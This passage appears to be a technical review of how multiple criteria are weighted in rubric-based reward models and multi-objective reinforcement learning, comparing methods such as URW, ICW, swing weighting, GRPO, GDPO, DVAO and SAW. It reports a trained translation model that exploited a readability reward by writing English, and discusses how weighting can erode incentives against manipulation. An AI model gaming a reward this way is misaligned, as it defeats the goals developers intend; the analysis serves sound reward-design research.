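| RM-Bench | 387 | 72.9 → 79.2 | 74.4 → 78.6 | 73.1 → 75.7 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 456 | 76.6 → 81.0 | 78.2 → 81.0 | 76.0 → 78.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 480 | 62.5 → 75.9 | 67.9 → 72.1 | 73.0 → 76.9 |

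URW is ahead in all 15 comparisons, by 4.7 points on average. Voting alone, across the six wordings with equal weights, gains 1.2 points, while applying the weights to verdicts from a single wording gains 2.7, so most of the benefit depends on the weighting.

Part of the advantage of unequal weights may come from breaking ties. Equal weights on a handful of yes-or-no criteria often give two responses the same total, which counts as half correct, whereas unequal weights almost always produce a winner. The simplest alternative is to average the six answers without rounding them to a verdict, which would also break ties and would need no labelled cases. Pan and colleagues don't list it as a separate baseline.

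They also trained two models for 150 steps with each type of reward. Qwen 3 8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, was 76.5% with URW and 61.9% with equal weights. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 65.7% with URW and 55.1% with equal weights. GLM 4 9B scored 48.7% with URW and 30.0% with equal weights on Arena-Hard, and 50.0% and 33.3% on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are surprisingly large compared with those in ranking. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and neither benchmark measures safety. The GPQA-Diamond accuracy also excludes responses without a readable answer.

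### Reward gain imbalance

A judge can be equally consistent on two criteria and still give them unequal influence, because its scores may react more strongly to one than to the other. Fan and colleagues measure this with scores that compare the judge's probabilities of answering yes and no. They split the score on criterion $k$ into three parts:

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

The baseline $a_k$ is the average score of responses that fail the criterion. $Y_k$ is 1 if the response truly meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The gain $\Delta_k$ is how much higher the average score is for responses that meet the criterion. The residual $\varepsilon_k$ is the remaining error.

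Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 5 and baselines of 0. Response I meets the last two criteria and response J meets only the first. If all criteria matter equally, response I should rank higher. But with no residual error, its scores add up to 15 and response J's add up to 30. Fan and colleagues call this reward gain imbalance. With Mistral-7B as the judge, raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

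Dividing each score by its gain would make every criterion count the same, but it would also divide the residuals by that gain. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 5 on all three criteria, it becomes 0.17 on the first criterion and 1 on the third. The noise on the third criterion is then as large as the difference between meeting the criterion and failing it. Fan and colleagues give this as part of their explanation for the five-point drop in correctly ranked groups when they used true labels to equalize the gains.

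The value-times-reliability formula supports their explanation. If half of the responses meet each criterion and the errors are independent, the three reliabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Criteria of equal value should therefore have influence in those proportions. Equal weights on the raw scores give 0.9, 0.3 and 0.15, which is much closer than the equal influence that results from dividing by the gains. (Even the best weights would misrank I and J, because they minimize the average error and can't get every pair right.)

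The experiment is weaker evidence against equal influence than it first appears, however, because a detail of the procedure may account for much of the drop. Fan and colleagues estimated the gains separately in each small group of responses. If all the responses in a group met a criterion, or all failed it, they had no gain to estimate, so they left that criterion on its original scale. A raw difference of 3 on such a criterion, between two responses that both meet it, then outweighs two criteria rescaled to a gain of 1. At least one criterion was left unscaled in 114 of the 417 groups in PointRubric, the dataset behind that drop, and in 444 of the 565 groups in RubricHub-6. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, equalizing lowered the result on RubricHub-6 from 37.0% to 22.0%, but only from 36.1% to 30.6% when the scores were probabilities, whose original scale is already close to 0 to 1.

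### Dual-Center Clipping

Fan and colleagues' own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores and leaves the gains alone. It pools the scores of all responses in a group on all criteria, sorts them, and splits them into a low and a high cluster so that the scores lie as close as possible to their cluster's median. The two medians, $c_-$ and $c_+$, become limits for every score:

$$h_{ik} = \min\{c_+, \max\{c_-, D_{ik}\}\}$$

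Here $D_{ik}$ is the score of response $i$ on criterion $k$. If the limits in the example were 0 and 12, J's score of 30 would become 12, and J would lose to I by 15 to 12. The method needs no labels, and the limits can be recomputed for each rollout group during training.

This table gives the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly:

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Both limits | Upper limit only |
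|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 42.1 | 40.5 |

The gains from clipping are 8, 7, 2 and 29 groups, so only the last is large. The lower limit makes almost no difference overall, with 1,007 groups ranked correctly compared with 1,004 without it. It could do harm for safety rules, because a violation the judge is certain about would count no more than an ordinary failure.

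The effect on training was clearer. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks three times with each reward. Its score on WritingBench, another test of writing quality, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 when the reward used raw scores and to 52.2 when it used clipped scores. Runs with the same reward differed by well under a point.

Importance weights don't remove the imbalance either. PointRubric gives hard criteria three times the weight of soft ones. Even when Fan and colleagues defined the correct ranking by those same weights, using them in the reward lowered the share of correctly ranked groups in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two.

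### Rules that are important but hard to judge

Pan and colleagues observe that format is usually easy to check, while tone and helpfulness are harder. Safety criteria probably differ from one another in the same way. A judge can easily see whether a response includes a required warning, but it is harder to tell whether the response manipulates the user. Weighting by reliability therefore shifts the reward towards criteria that are easy to check.

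Suppose a developer values the warning and the absence of manipulation equally, but the reliabilities of their scores are 0.9 and 0.3. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. If training raises the average warning score by 0.2 and lowers the average score for avoiding manipulation by 0.5, the reward rises by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.025, although the model has become worse by the developer's own values. Giving the less reliable score a lower weight helps to rank individual responses. Over thousands of training examples, however, independent errors largely cancel, while the lower weight keeps reducing the incentive to avoid manipulation. Noise also slows training, so some reduction in weight may still be worthwhile, but not necessarily the same amount.

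URW can have a similar effect within a single response. Suppose two responses each pass four rules unanimously and fail the privacy rule, one by six votes to none and the other by five to one. With the weights from the earlier example, the first scores 4/5, or 0.80, and the second scores 4/4.2, or 0.95. A violation detected with five of the six wordings lowers the score only about a quarter as much as one detected with all six. If the harm is serious, a developer might prefer to send the disputed case to a person.

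### Improving the judge or the criterion

A developer can often reduce the error itself. When Fan and colleagues replaced Mistral-7B with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the share of groups ranked correctly from raw scores rose by 9.6 points on PointRubric and 22.1 on RubricHub-6. Clipping Mistral-7B's scores instead raised the share by 1.9 and 1.2 points.

Improving the criteria can matter even more than reweighting them. On RubricBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro with equal weights chose the preferred response 78.0% of the time using criteria that people had checked, but only 50.1% of the time, no better than chance, using criteria written by a language model. Reweighting the model-written criteria with URW raised accuracy only to 51.5%. On ResearchQA, the gap between the two kinds of criteria was smaller (63.3% against 55.3%), but URW again closed little of it.

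Changing the instructions doesn't always help, though. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured set of criteria with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's accuracy by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With another judge and another set of responses, the effect differed in size, and on hard questions it reversed. The developer has to test a new wording with the judge that will use it.

*Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) tests whether revised rating instructions make several models' ratings agree more closely, and separately compares model ratings with human ones. Both tests are necessary because a revision can raise agreement by changing what the ratings measure. If a developer replaces "the response does not manipulate the user" with "the response contains no threats", judges will probably agree more often, but their ratings will no longer cover flattery or false urgency.

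## Setting how much each objective matters

A developer could have perfectly reliable counts of how often a model reveals private information and how often it encourages violence, and still not know how many privacy leaks are as bad as one response that encourages violence. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. The weights in a weighted sum imply such trade-offs, even if nobody has thought about them.

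The right weight for a criterion also depends on the range its scale covers. If scores run from 0 to 1, the weight is the value of moving from 0 to 1. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) and von Winterfeldt and Edwards's *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986) are standard texts on setting weights by asking people how much they value such moves.

### Swing weighting

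Suppose a developer has to choose between three versions of a model. The table gives invented rates per million conversations:

| Version | Privacy leaks | Violent responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 25 |
| B | 500 | 10 |
| C | 300 | 50 |

A UK government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), recommends swing weighting. The developer compares the swings from worst to best on each criterion, which here are cutting leaks from 500 to 100 and cutting violent responses from 50 to 10. The more valuable swing gets 100 points, and the developer rates the other against it. If the cut in violent responses gets 100 points and the cut in leaks gets 50, the weights are 2/3 for violent responses and 1/3 for leaks. After max-min scaling, A scores 0.75, B scores 0.67 and C scores 0.17.

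These answers imply a trade-off that the developer can check. Forty fewer violent responses are worth 100 points, or 2.5 points each, and 400 fewer leaks are worth 50 points, or 0.125 each. One violent response therefore counts as much as 20 leaks. If that seems wrong, the developer should change the weights.

Adding a version D, with 900 leaks and 30 violent responses, shouldn't affect the choice between the others, because D is worse than A on both criteria. But it doubles the range of leaks from 400 to 800. At 0.125 points per leak, the swing in leaks is now worth 100 points, so each criterion should get a weight of 1/2. A then stays ahead of B, by 0.81 to 0.75. If the developer keeps the old weights, B comes first, by 0.83 to 0.75, because one violent response now counts as much as 40 leaks.

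In general, if a criterion has the range $R_j$ and each unit on it has the value $v_j$, its weight should be

$$w_j = \frac{v_j R_j}{\sum_k v_k R_k}$$

A criterion should get a lower weight when its range is narrower, as with installed cost in the Indian energy table. In the guide's example, a family choosing between cars that are all about equally safe should give safety a low weight, however much it matters to them.

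The decision matrix shows the range of scores on each criterion but not how bad a developer considers each kind of failure. A second developer might consider one violent response as bad as 200 leaks. For the same four versions, this developer needs weights of 0.91 for violence and 0.09 for leaks, whereas the first needs 0.5 for each. Any formula that uses only the matrix gives both developers the same weights, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

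The same applies to a judge's ratings from 0 to 1. If a 0 for privacy means the response published someone's home address, moving from 0 to 1 is worth far more than if 0 means the response mentioned a first name. A developer has to define both ends of the scale before choosing the weight.

### When trade-offs do not fit a weighted sum

*Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) explains when a weighted sum can represent someone's preferences. One requirement is that the person's trade-offs be consistent. Suppose they value cutting leaks from 500 to 300 as much as cutting violent responses from 50 to 40, and value cutting leaks from 300 to 100 just as much. The two cuts in leaks must then have the same value, so if the first is also worth as much as cutting violent responses from 20 to 10, the second must be too.

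Morton gives the example of a house buyer whose preferences break this requirement because he values extra space only if the house is cheap enough to leave money for parties. Helpfulness and safety can interact in a similar way. More detail usually improves an answer about baking bread, but it makes an answer about building a bomb worse. No single weight for detail is right for both, so the developer has to redefine the criterion or treat the two kinds of request separately.

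### People adjust too little for range

Swing weighting works only if people respond to the ranges, and experiments show that they respond too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and measured how much people changed their weights. Their range sensitivity index is 0 if a person doesn't change a weight and 1 if the person changes it by the right amount. Monat (2009) reports in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* that the index ran from 0.17 to 0.75 in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments and averaged 0.34.

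The index compares odds, meaning a weight divided by the rest of the total:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\dfrac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} - \dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{\dfrac{\lambda^*}{1-\lambda^*} - \dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the old weight, $\lambda$ is the person's new weight and $\lambda^*$ is the correct new weight. When version D joins the comparison, the weight for leaks should rise from 1/3 to 1/2. A developer with an index of 0.34 would raise it only to 0.40 and still choose B. To choose A, the developer would need an index above 0.5.

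How an analyst asks the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking. By Monat's account, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they stated trade-offs. A developer should therefore ask how many privacy leaks are as bad as one violent response, rather than how important privacy is.

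One explanation is that people judge importance against a broad set of plausible options they already have in mind, regardless of which options they are given. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) reached this conclusion in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, after finding that people's weights hardly changed with the range of the alternatives.

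Monat recommends working with this habit. The decision-maker draws on experience to name an excellent value and a terrible value, uses them as the ends of a fixed scale, and applies ordinary importance weights to that scale. Monat tested the idea on 42 students and staff who compared three cars priced within 200 dollars of one another. The Saturn cost 100 dollars more than the Cavalier, tied with it on performance, and was slightly better on fuel economy and style. The Cavalier came out ahead in six people's scores with swing weights and in none with fixed scales.

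Monat counts those six results as errors, but a buyer could reasonably prefer to save the 100 dollars. The experiments also used cases chosen because swing weights were likely to fail. The weights people gave price when the two methods disagreed are more convincing. The median was 0.36 for price in general and fell only to 0.33 for a difference of 200 dollars.

Fixed scales still require thinking about trade-offs. The price that people called terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If two buyers give price the same weight but one buyer's scale is four times as wide, that buyer values each dollar a quarter as much relative to the other criteria. But fixed scales suit reward design, because their ends don't move when a new batch of responses contains an unusually bad one.

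### The case for weights computed from data

Swing weighting needs someone with the authority to make the trade-offs and the time to think about them. Wang and colleagues point out that objective methods don't need such a person. This matters when every prompt has its own checklist, because nobody can hold a workshop to set weights for each of several thousand prompts.

Computed weights can also limit bias. With swing weights, a developer who wants version B to win could adjust the weights until it does. Wolny says objective methods are repeatable and independent of personal judgement, and notes that swing weighting has no built-in check that the answers are consistent.

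The protection against bias is weaker than it looks, because a developer can still steer the weights by choosing the scaling, as Mukhametzyanov warned. Committing to a formula and a scaling before seeing the results would prevent this, but so would committing to a set of trade-offs in advance. Equal weights also need no decision-maker and are easier to explain. Paruolo and colleagues report that an index of market regulation switched from weights based on principal component analysis to a simpler and more transparent method.

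### Pairwise comparisons by a language model

Yang and colleagues have a language model judge how important the criteria are. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), adapts a procedure Thomas Saaty published in 1977. Saaty's procedure compares the criteria two at a time and records how many times as important one is as the other.

ICW simplifies the question to which of two criteria matters more for the user's prompt, with "neither" as an allowed answer. The model answers twice, once with the criteria in each order, and the answer counts only if it is the same both times. The more important criterion then gets a fixed ratio $\alpha$, and the other gets $1/\alpha$. If neither is chosen, both get 1.

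Suppose a user wants a reference letter for a former employee, and $\alpha$ is 2. The model ranks protecting private details above accuracy, and both above a friendly tone:

| | Privacy | Accuracy | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Tone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

No set of weights fits this table exactly. If privacy counts twice as much as accuracy, and accuracy twice as much as tone, privacy should count four times as much as tone, but the table says two. Saaty's compromise is the principal eigenvector, the solution of

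$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

where $A$ is the table, $w$ is the list of weights and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest number for which a solution exists. The weights here are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

With $K$ criteria, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $K$ if the comparisons are perfectly consistent, and is larger otherwise. In the example it is 3.05. If the model had ranked tone above privacy, the three judgements would form a circle, $\lambda_{\max}$ would be 3.5, and all the weights would be 1/3. When the inconsistency exceeds a threshold, ICW has the model reconsider every pair in light of its earlier answers and reasons, and keeps the new table only if it is more consistent. Consistent judgements aren't necessarily correct, since a model that called every pair a tie would also be perfectly consistent.

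The fixed ratio also limits how unequal the weights can be. The weights add up to 1 and every entry of $A$ lies between $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so every entry of $Aw$ does too. No criterion can get more than $\alpha^2$ times the weight of another, which is four times in the example. A letter that reveals private details but is accurate and friendly scores 0.51, while one that protects privacy but fails the other two criteria scores 0.49. A developer who finds this ranking unacceptable may need a minimum standard for privacy instead of a larger weight.

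### What ICW gains

The largest gain over equal weights was on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, where the share of correctly judged pairs rose from 72.0% to 76.2%. This is a gain of 4.2 percentage points, which Yang and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 5.79%. The smallest gain across the six benchmarks was 1.3 points. ICW gained 2.6 points on average, while directly asking the same model, GPT-4.1, for numerical weights gained 0.2.

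Comparing criteria in pairs doesn't fully explain the difference, because MAPLE, another pairwise method, gained about 1 point, while asking for rough levels of importance gained 1.5. Asking about each pair separately does seem to help, since putting all the pairs into one query lowered ICW's accuracy on JudgeBench from 78.3% to 75.8%. When Yang and colleagues changed the model that checks whether responses meet the criteria, ICW still beat equal weights in 29 of 30 combinations of checking model and benchmark.

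They then trained three models with each kind of reward. The table gives win rates in percent on two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard:

| Model and test | Before training | Equal weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 16.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arena-Hard | 25.9 | 27.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 30.1 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 51.9 | 56.2 | 59.8 |
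| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 42.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 73.5 | 74.5 | 76.5 |

ICW beat both equal and whitened weights on all 15 measures in the experiment. But GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the trained models' responses, so part of the gain may come from training the models to write responses that GPT-4.1 rates highly. This can't explain the whole gain, because another method whose weights GPT-4.1 set did worse than ICW on 14 of the 15 measures. Yang and colleagues report no separate results for safety.

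### Whose values the model expresses

ICW's instructions define the more important criterion as the one that a response should lose more credit for failing. This is a better question than "how important is privacy?" For yes-or-no criteria, it is close to a swing question, because the range always runs from failing to passing.

The answers still have to come from someone's values. The instructions tell the model to start from what the user's prompt requests, and to rank criteria tied to those requests above general quality. This makes sense for a test of following instructions but could be dangerous for safety rules. If a user asks for a stranger's home address, the prompt requests the address and doesn't mention the stranger's privacy, so a model that followed the instructions closely could give the privacy rule a low weight.

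Where the instructions leave room for judgement, the weights reflect whatever priorities the model acquired in training. Swapping GPT-4.1 for four other models changed the accuracy only slightly, but that doesn't show the weights are neutral, since the models may share the same priorities. The benchmarks mostly test whether the weights predict which response people prefer overall, and the people who label those preferences usually don't include anyone harmed by the response.

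Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare, and suggest adding comparisons by experts. A developer could do the same for safety by setting the comparisons that involve safety rules by hand and leaving the rest to the model.

### Stated weights and actual influence

Even carefully chosen weights often fail to match the influence that criteria have on the total. Paruolo and colleagues measured the gap in six published indices that rank universities or countries. Their measure of a criterion's influence is

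$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x_j]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

where $y$ is the total and $x_j$ is the score on criterion $j$. This is the share of the variance in the total that would disappear, on average, if the criterion were held fixed. Unlike the effective weight based on covariance, it is never negative and also captures relationships that aren't straight lines.

In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only 9% of the total influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% to 33%, yet all four indicators had about the same influence. The gap between weight and influence was largest in the Sustainable Society Index, which gives equal weight to the sustainable use of resources and to the "Sustainable World" category. Holding the first constant would remove about 65% of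 the variance in the total, compared with less than 10% for the second, because some categories are negatively correlated.

Paruolo and colleagues also calculated the weights that would give each criterion its stated influence. For the Sustainable Society Index, these weights would be 0.16 for resources and 0.41 for Sustainable World. For the other four indices they tried, at least one weight would have to be negative, so a country or university would lose points for doing better on that criterion.

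Readers tend to take weights as statements of importance, so these results are a good reason to publish each criterion's influence next to its weight. They are a weaker reason to change the weights. If Sustainable World had a weight of 0.41 and resources a weight of 0.16, one point on Sustainable World would be worth about 2.6 points on resources, even though the index's developers consider a point on each equally valuable. If the scales are right and the weights express the intended trade-offs, a criterion on which countries hardly differ should have little influence on their ranking.

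### When exact weights matter

Two papers suggest that choosing precise weights is often wasted effort. Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) argued that equal weights usually predict an outcome almost as well as the best weights, if every predictor is scored so that higher values go with a higher outcome. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) collected cases in which equally weighted sums predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than experts did.

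This result depends on how the criteria correlate. Suppose two criteria have the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$, and the correct weights are $w$ and $1-w$. The correlation between the correct total and the equally weighted total is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(1+\rho)/2}{\rho + (1-\rho)\big(w^2 + (1-w)^2\big)}}$$

For correct weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this gives the following values. The last column assumes normally distributed scores.

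| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between totals | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 94% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 83% |
| −0.8 | 0.49 | 66% |

Equal weights are nearly as good as the correct ones when the criteria agree. The four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index have an average correlation of 0.74, and Paruolo and colleagues call the indicators' weights "little more than cosmetic". But when the criteria conflict, equal weights put a third of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with half for random ordering.

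Wainer and Dawes were also concerned with predicting a single outcome. A developer who values privacy and helpfulness separately has no such outcome to predict, and the two often conflict on risky prompts, so weighting them takes more care than weighting ten safety rules that mostly agree.

The criteria conflict even more among the best options. Once a developer discards every version that another version beats on all criteria, any remaining version that is better on one criterion must be worse on another. In the earlier example, A beats C and D on both criteria, so only A and B remain. A has 400 fewer leaks than B but 15 more violent responses.

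The developer doesn't need exact weights to choose between A and B. Since 400 divided by 15 is about 27, B is better if one violent response is worse than about 27 leaks, and otherwise A is better. A developer who is unsure whether the right number is 5 or 20 can still choose A. If the number could be anywhere from 10 to 100, the developer needs to think harder about the harms, and more data on the spread of the scores won't help.

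## Weighting rewards while a model is being trained

A language model can learn from a score only if the score differs between responses, and these differences change as the model learns. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore use the spread of the scores to adjust the weights during training. A developer who has decided how many privacy leaks are as bad as one violent response could instead keep the same weights throughout training. The score on each criterion is called a reward in these methods.

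### Why training needs differences between responses

Most of these methods modify group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, GRPO samples a rollout group, scores every response and gives response $j$ the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_j$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the responses tie, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

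If a model follows a pass-or-fail rule 99% of the time, all the responses in a group of eight pass with probability $0.99^8$, or about 0.92, so about one group in thirteen contains a difference in scores to learn from. If the model followed the rule half of the time, more than 99% of groups would contain one.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how the size of these differences affects training. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the responses that the current model would produce for a prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

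$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long.

An accurate reward model can give scores with low variance, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.501 and 0.500 rank two responses as correctly as 0.9 and 0.1 do. Razin and colleagues show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in their proof ranks just enough pairs correctly to place one good response above all the others.

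The proofs assume very small training steps and exact gradients, and the comparison of the two reward models assumes a very simple language model. But Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters. In some cases, training on a substitute reward with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward.

GRPO partly avoids this problem by dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 0.501 and 0.500 produce the same advantages as 0.9 and 0.1. But GRPO magnifies a tiny difference even if it is only a scoring error.

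Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens an argument against adding rewards together. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, prove that a weighted average of several rewards has a lower variance than the single rewards, unless they are perfectly correlated. For medical questions, they measured a variance of 0.10 for the average and 0.16 to 0.20 for five separate groups of criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. Training on one group at a time raised their largest model's score from 0.762 to 0.788. They attribute the gain partly to the higher variance, but their method divides by the standard deviation, so the average's lower variance doesn't make its advantages smaller. The gain probably has another cause, perhaps the order in which the model learned the criteria, which affected their results.

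### GRPO with several rewards

The simplest way to use GRPO with several rewards is to add them up and compute the advantages from the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that this favours rewards with a high variance. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward $k$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

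where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. As in any weighted sum, a reward's effective weight depends on its spread.

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. An English sentence got 0.99 for readability, although it was useless as a translation.

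The MO-GRPO method standardizes each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. A separate judge preferred the trained Llama model's translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time when the training used MO-GRPO, and 35.6% of the time when it used GRPO.

They also tested a case in which the extra spread was pure noise. The model had to choose among 50 actions, and three rewards measured each action's value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly because the noisiest reward dominated the total, and MO-GRPO did better. But standardizing is still far from the best choice here. At the start of training, it gives the most precise reward about ten times the weight of the noisiest, whereas inverse-variance weighting would give it 10,000 times the weight.

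### GDPO

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed a method that also standardizes each reward first. Its advantages are

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{kj} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $r_{kj}$ is reward $k$ for response $j$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward in the group. GDPO then standardizes the advantages again over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable when the developer adds more rewards.

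The GDPO paper's main example has two responses scored on two pass-or-fail tests. The first response always fails both. The second passes one test in the first case and both in the second, so the total rewards are 0 and 1, then 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. Before its final standardization, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so it reinforces passing both tests more strongly than passing one.

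Liu, Dong and colleagues also count the distinct advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces more. This is weak evidence for the method, because adding random numbers to the rewards would increase the count as well. One of their examples is wrong too. If three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, every total is 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. Contrary to what they write, GDPO does the same, because the two sets of standardized scores are exact opposites and add up to zero.

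GDPO can also cancel differences that matter. Suppose response A scores 0.02 higher than B on privacy, and B scores 0.8 higher than A on non-violence. In a group of two, each standardized reward is 0.71 for the better response and −0.71 for the worse one, regardless of the size of the gap. With equal weights, both responses get an advantage of zero, so the model doesn't learn to prefer the much less violent one. In larger groups, the rewards rarely cancel exactly, but a reward on which the responses hardly differ still has as much influence as one on which they differ greatly.

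GDPO nonetheless did better than GRPO in most of the developers' own tests. In five training runs on tool use with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted responses was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a model twice as large, accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes the two cases in the example, but the smaller model never learned the format when trained that way.

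### DVAO

Dynamic variance-adaptive advantage optimization (DVAO) came out in May 2026. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, start from the standardized rewards but replace each weight $w_k$ with

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

They describe this as giving more weight to rewards with a strong learning signal and less to noisy ones with a low variance. But the standardized reward already contains a division by $\sigma_k$, which cancels the multiplication:

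$$\sum_k \tilde w_k\, \frac{r_{kj} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k (r_{kj} - \mu_k)}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

DVAO's numerator is the ordinary weighted sum minus its average. GRPO divides the same numerator by the standard deviation of the total. DVAO therefore ranks the responses within a group in the same order as GRPO, and all its advantages are smaller by the same factor. Jiang and colleagues use this identity in their proofs, but it also means that DVAO doesn't favour high-variance rewards any more than a plain sum does.

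DVAO and GRPO differ in how much influence each prompt has. For two rewards with equal weights, equal spread and a correlation of $\rho$, DVAO's advantages are $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times as large as GRPO's. The factor is 1 if the rewards agree perfectly, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 0.32 at a correlation of −0.8. DVAO thus makes the model learn less from prompts on which the objectives conflict. *CorrGRPO* (2026) also works this way, since it keeps the centred total and the chosen weights and changes only the denominator.

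### SAW

SAW, from June 2026, weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation in the current batch. It can be added to GRPO, where it weights raw rewards, or to GDPO, where it weights standardized rewards.

With raw rewards, SAW counts the spread twice, as objective weighting does in MCDA. With standardized rewards, the spread cancels out. If the group has the same mean and standard deviation as the batch, each term becomes

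$$\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k} \cdot \frac{r_{kj} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} = \frac{r_{kj} - \mu_k}{\mu_k}$$

So a point on a reward counts more when the average on that reward is low, however widely the scores vary.

This table compares the methods using the earlier ratings of four responses. It treats the responses as one group and one batch, gives both rewards equal starting weights, and leaves out the final standardization over the batch. SAW is the version for standardized rewards.

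| Response | Privacy | Non-violence | GRPO | GDPO | DVAO | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.17 | 0.20 | −0.84 | −1.02 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.65 | −0.51 | −0.47 | −0.46 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.39 | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.43 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 1.14 |

Only GDPO changes the order. It would make response A more likely because A scores best on non-violence, even though the difference is only 0.1. The other three methods would make A less likely.

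The coefficient of variation breaks down when the mean is near or below zero, so SAW first subtracts the lowest possible value from rewards that can be negative. One example is the correctness reward in its tool-use experiments, which runs from −3 to 3. *SAW* states that this shift preserves the order of the coefficients, but the shift can reverse it. For example, a correctness reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a coefficient of 1, which falls to 0.25 after adding 3. An unshifted format reward with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a coefficient of 0.5, so it moves from second place to first. *SAW* acknowledges in its discussion of limitations that a shift changes the coefficients.

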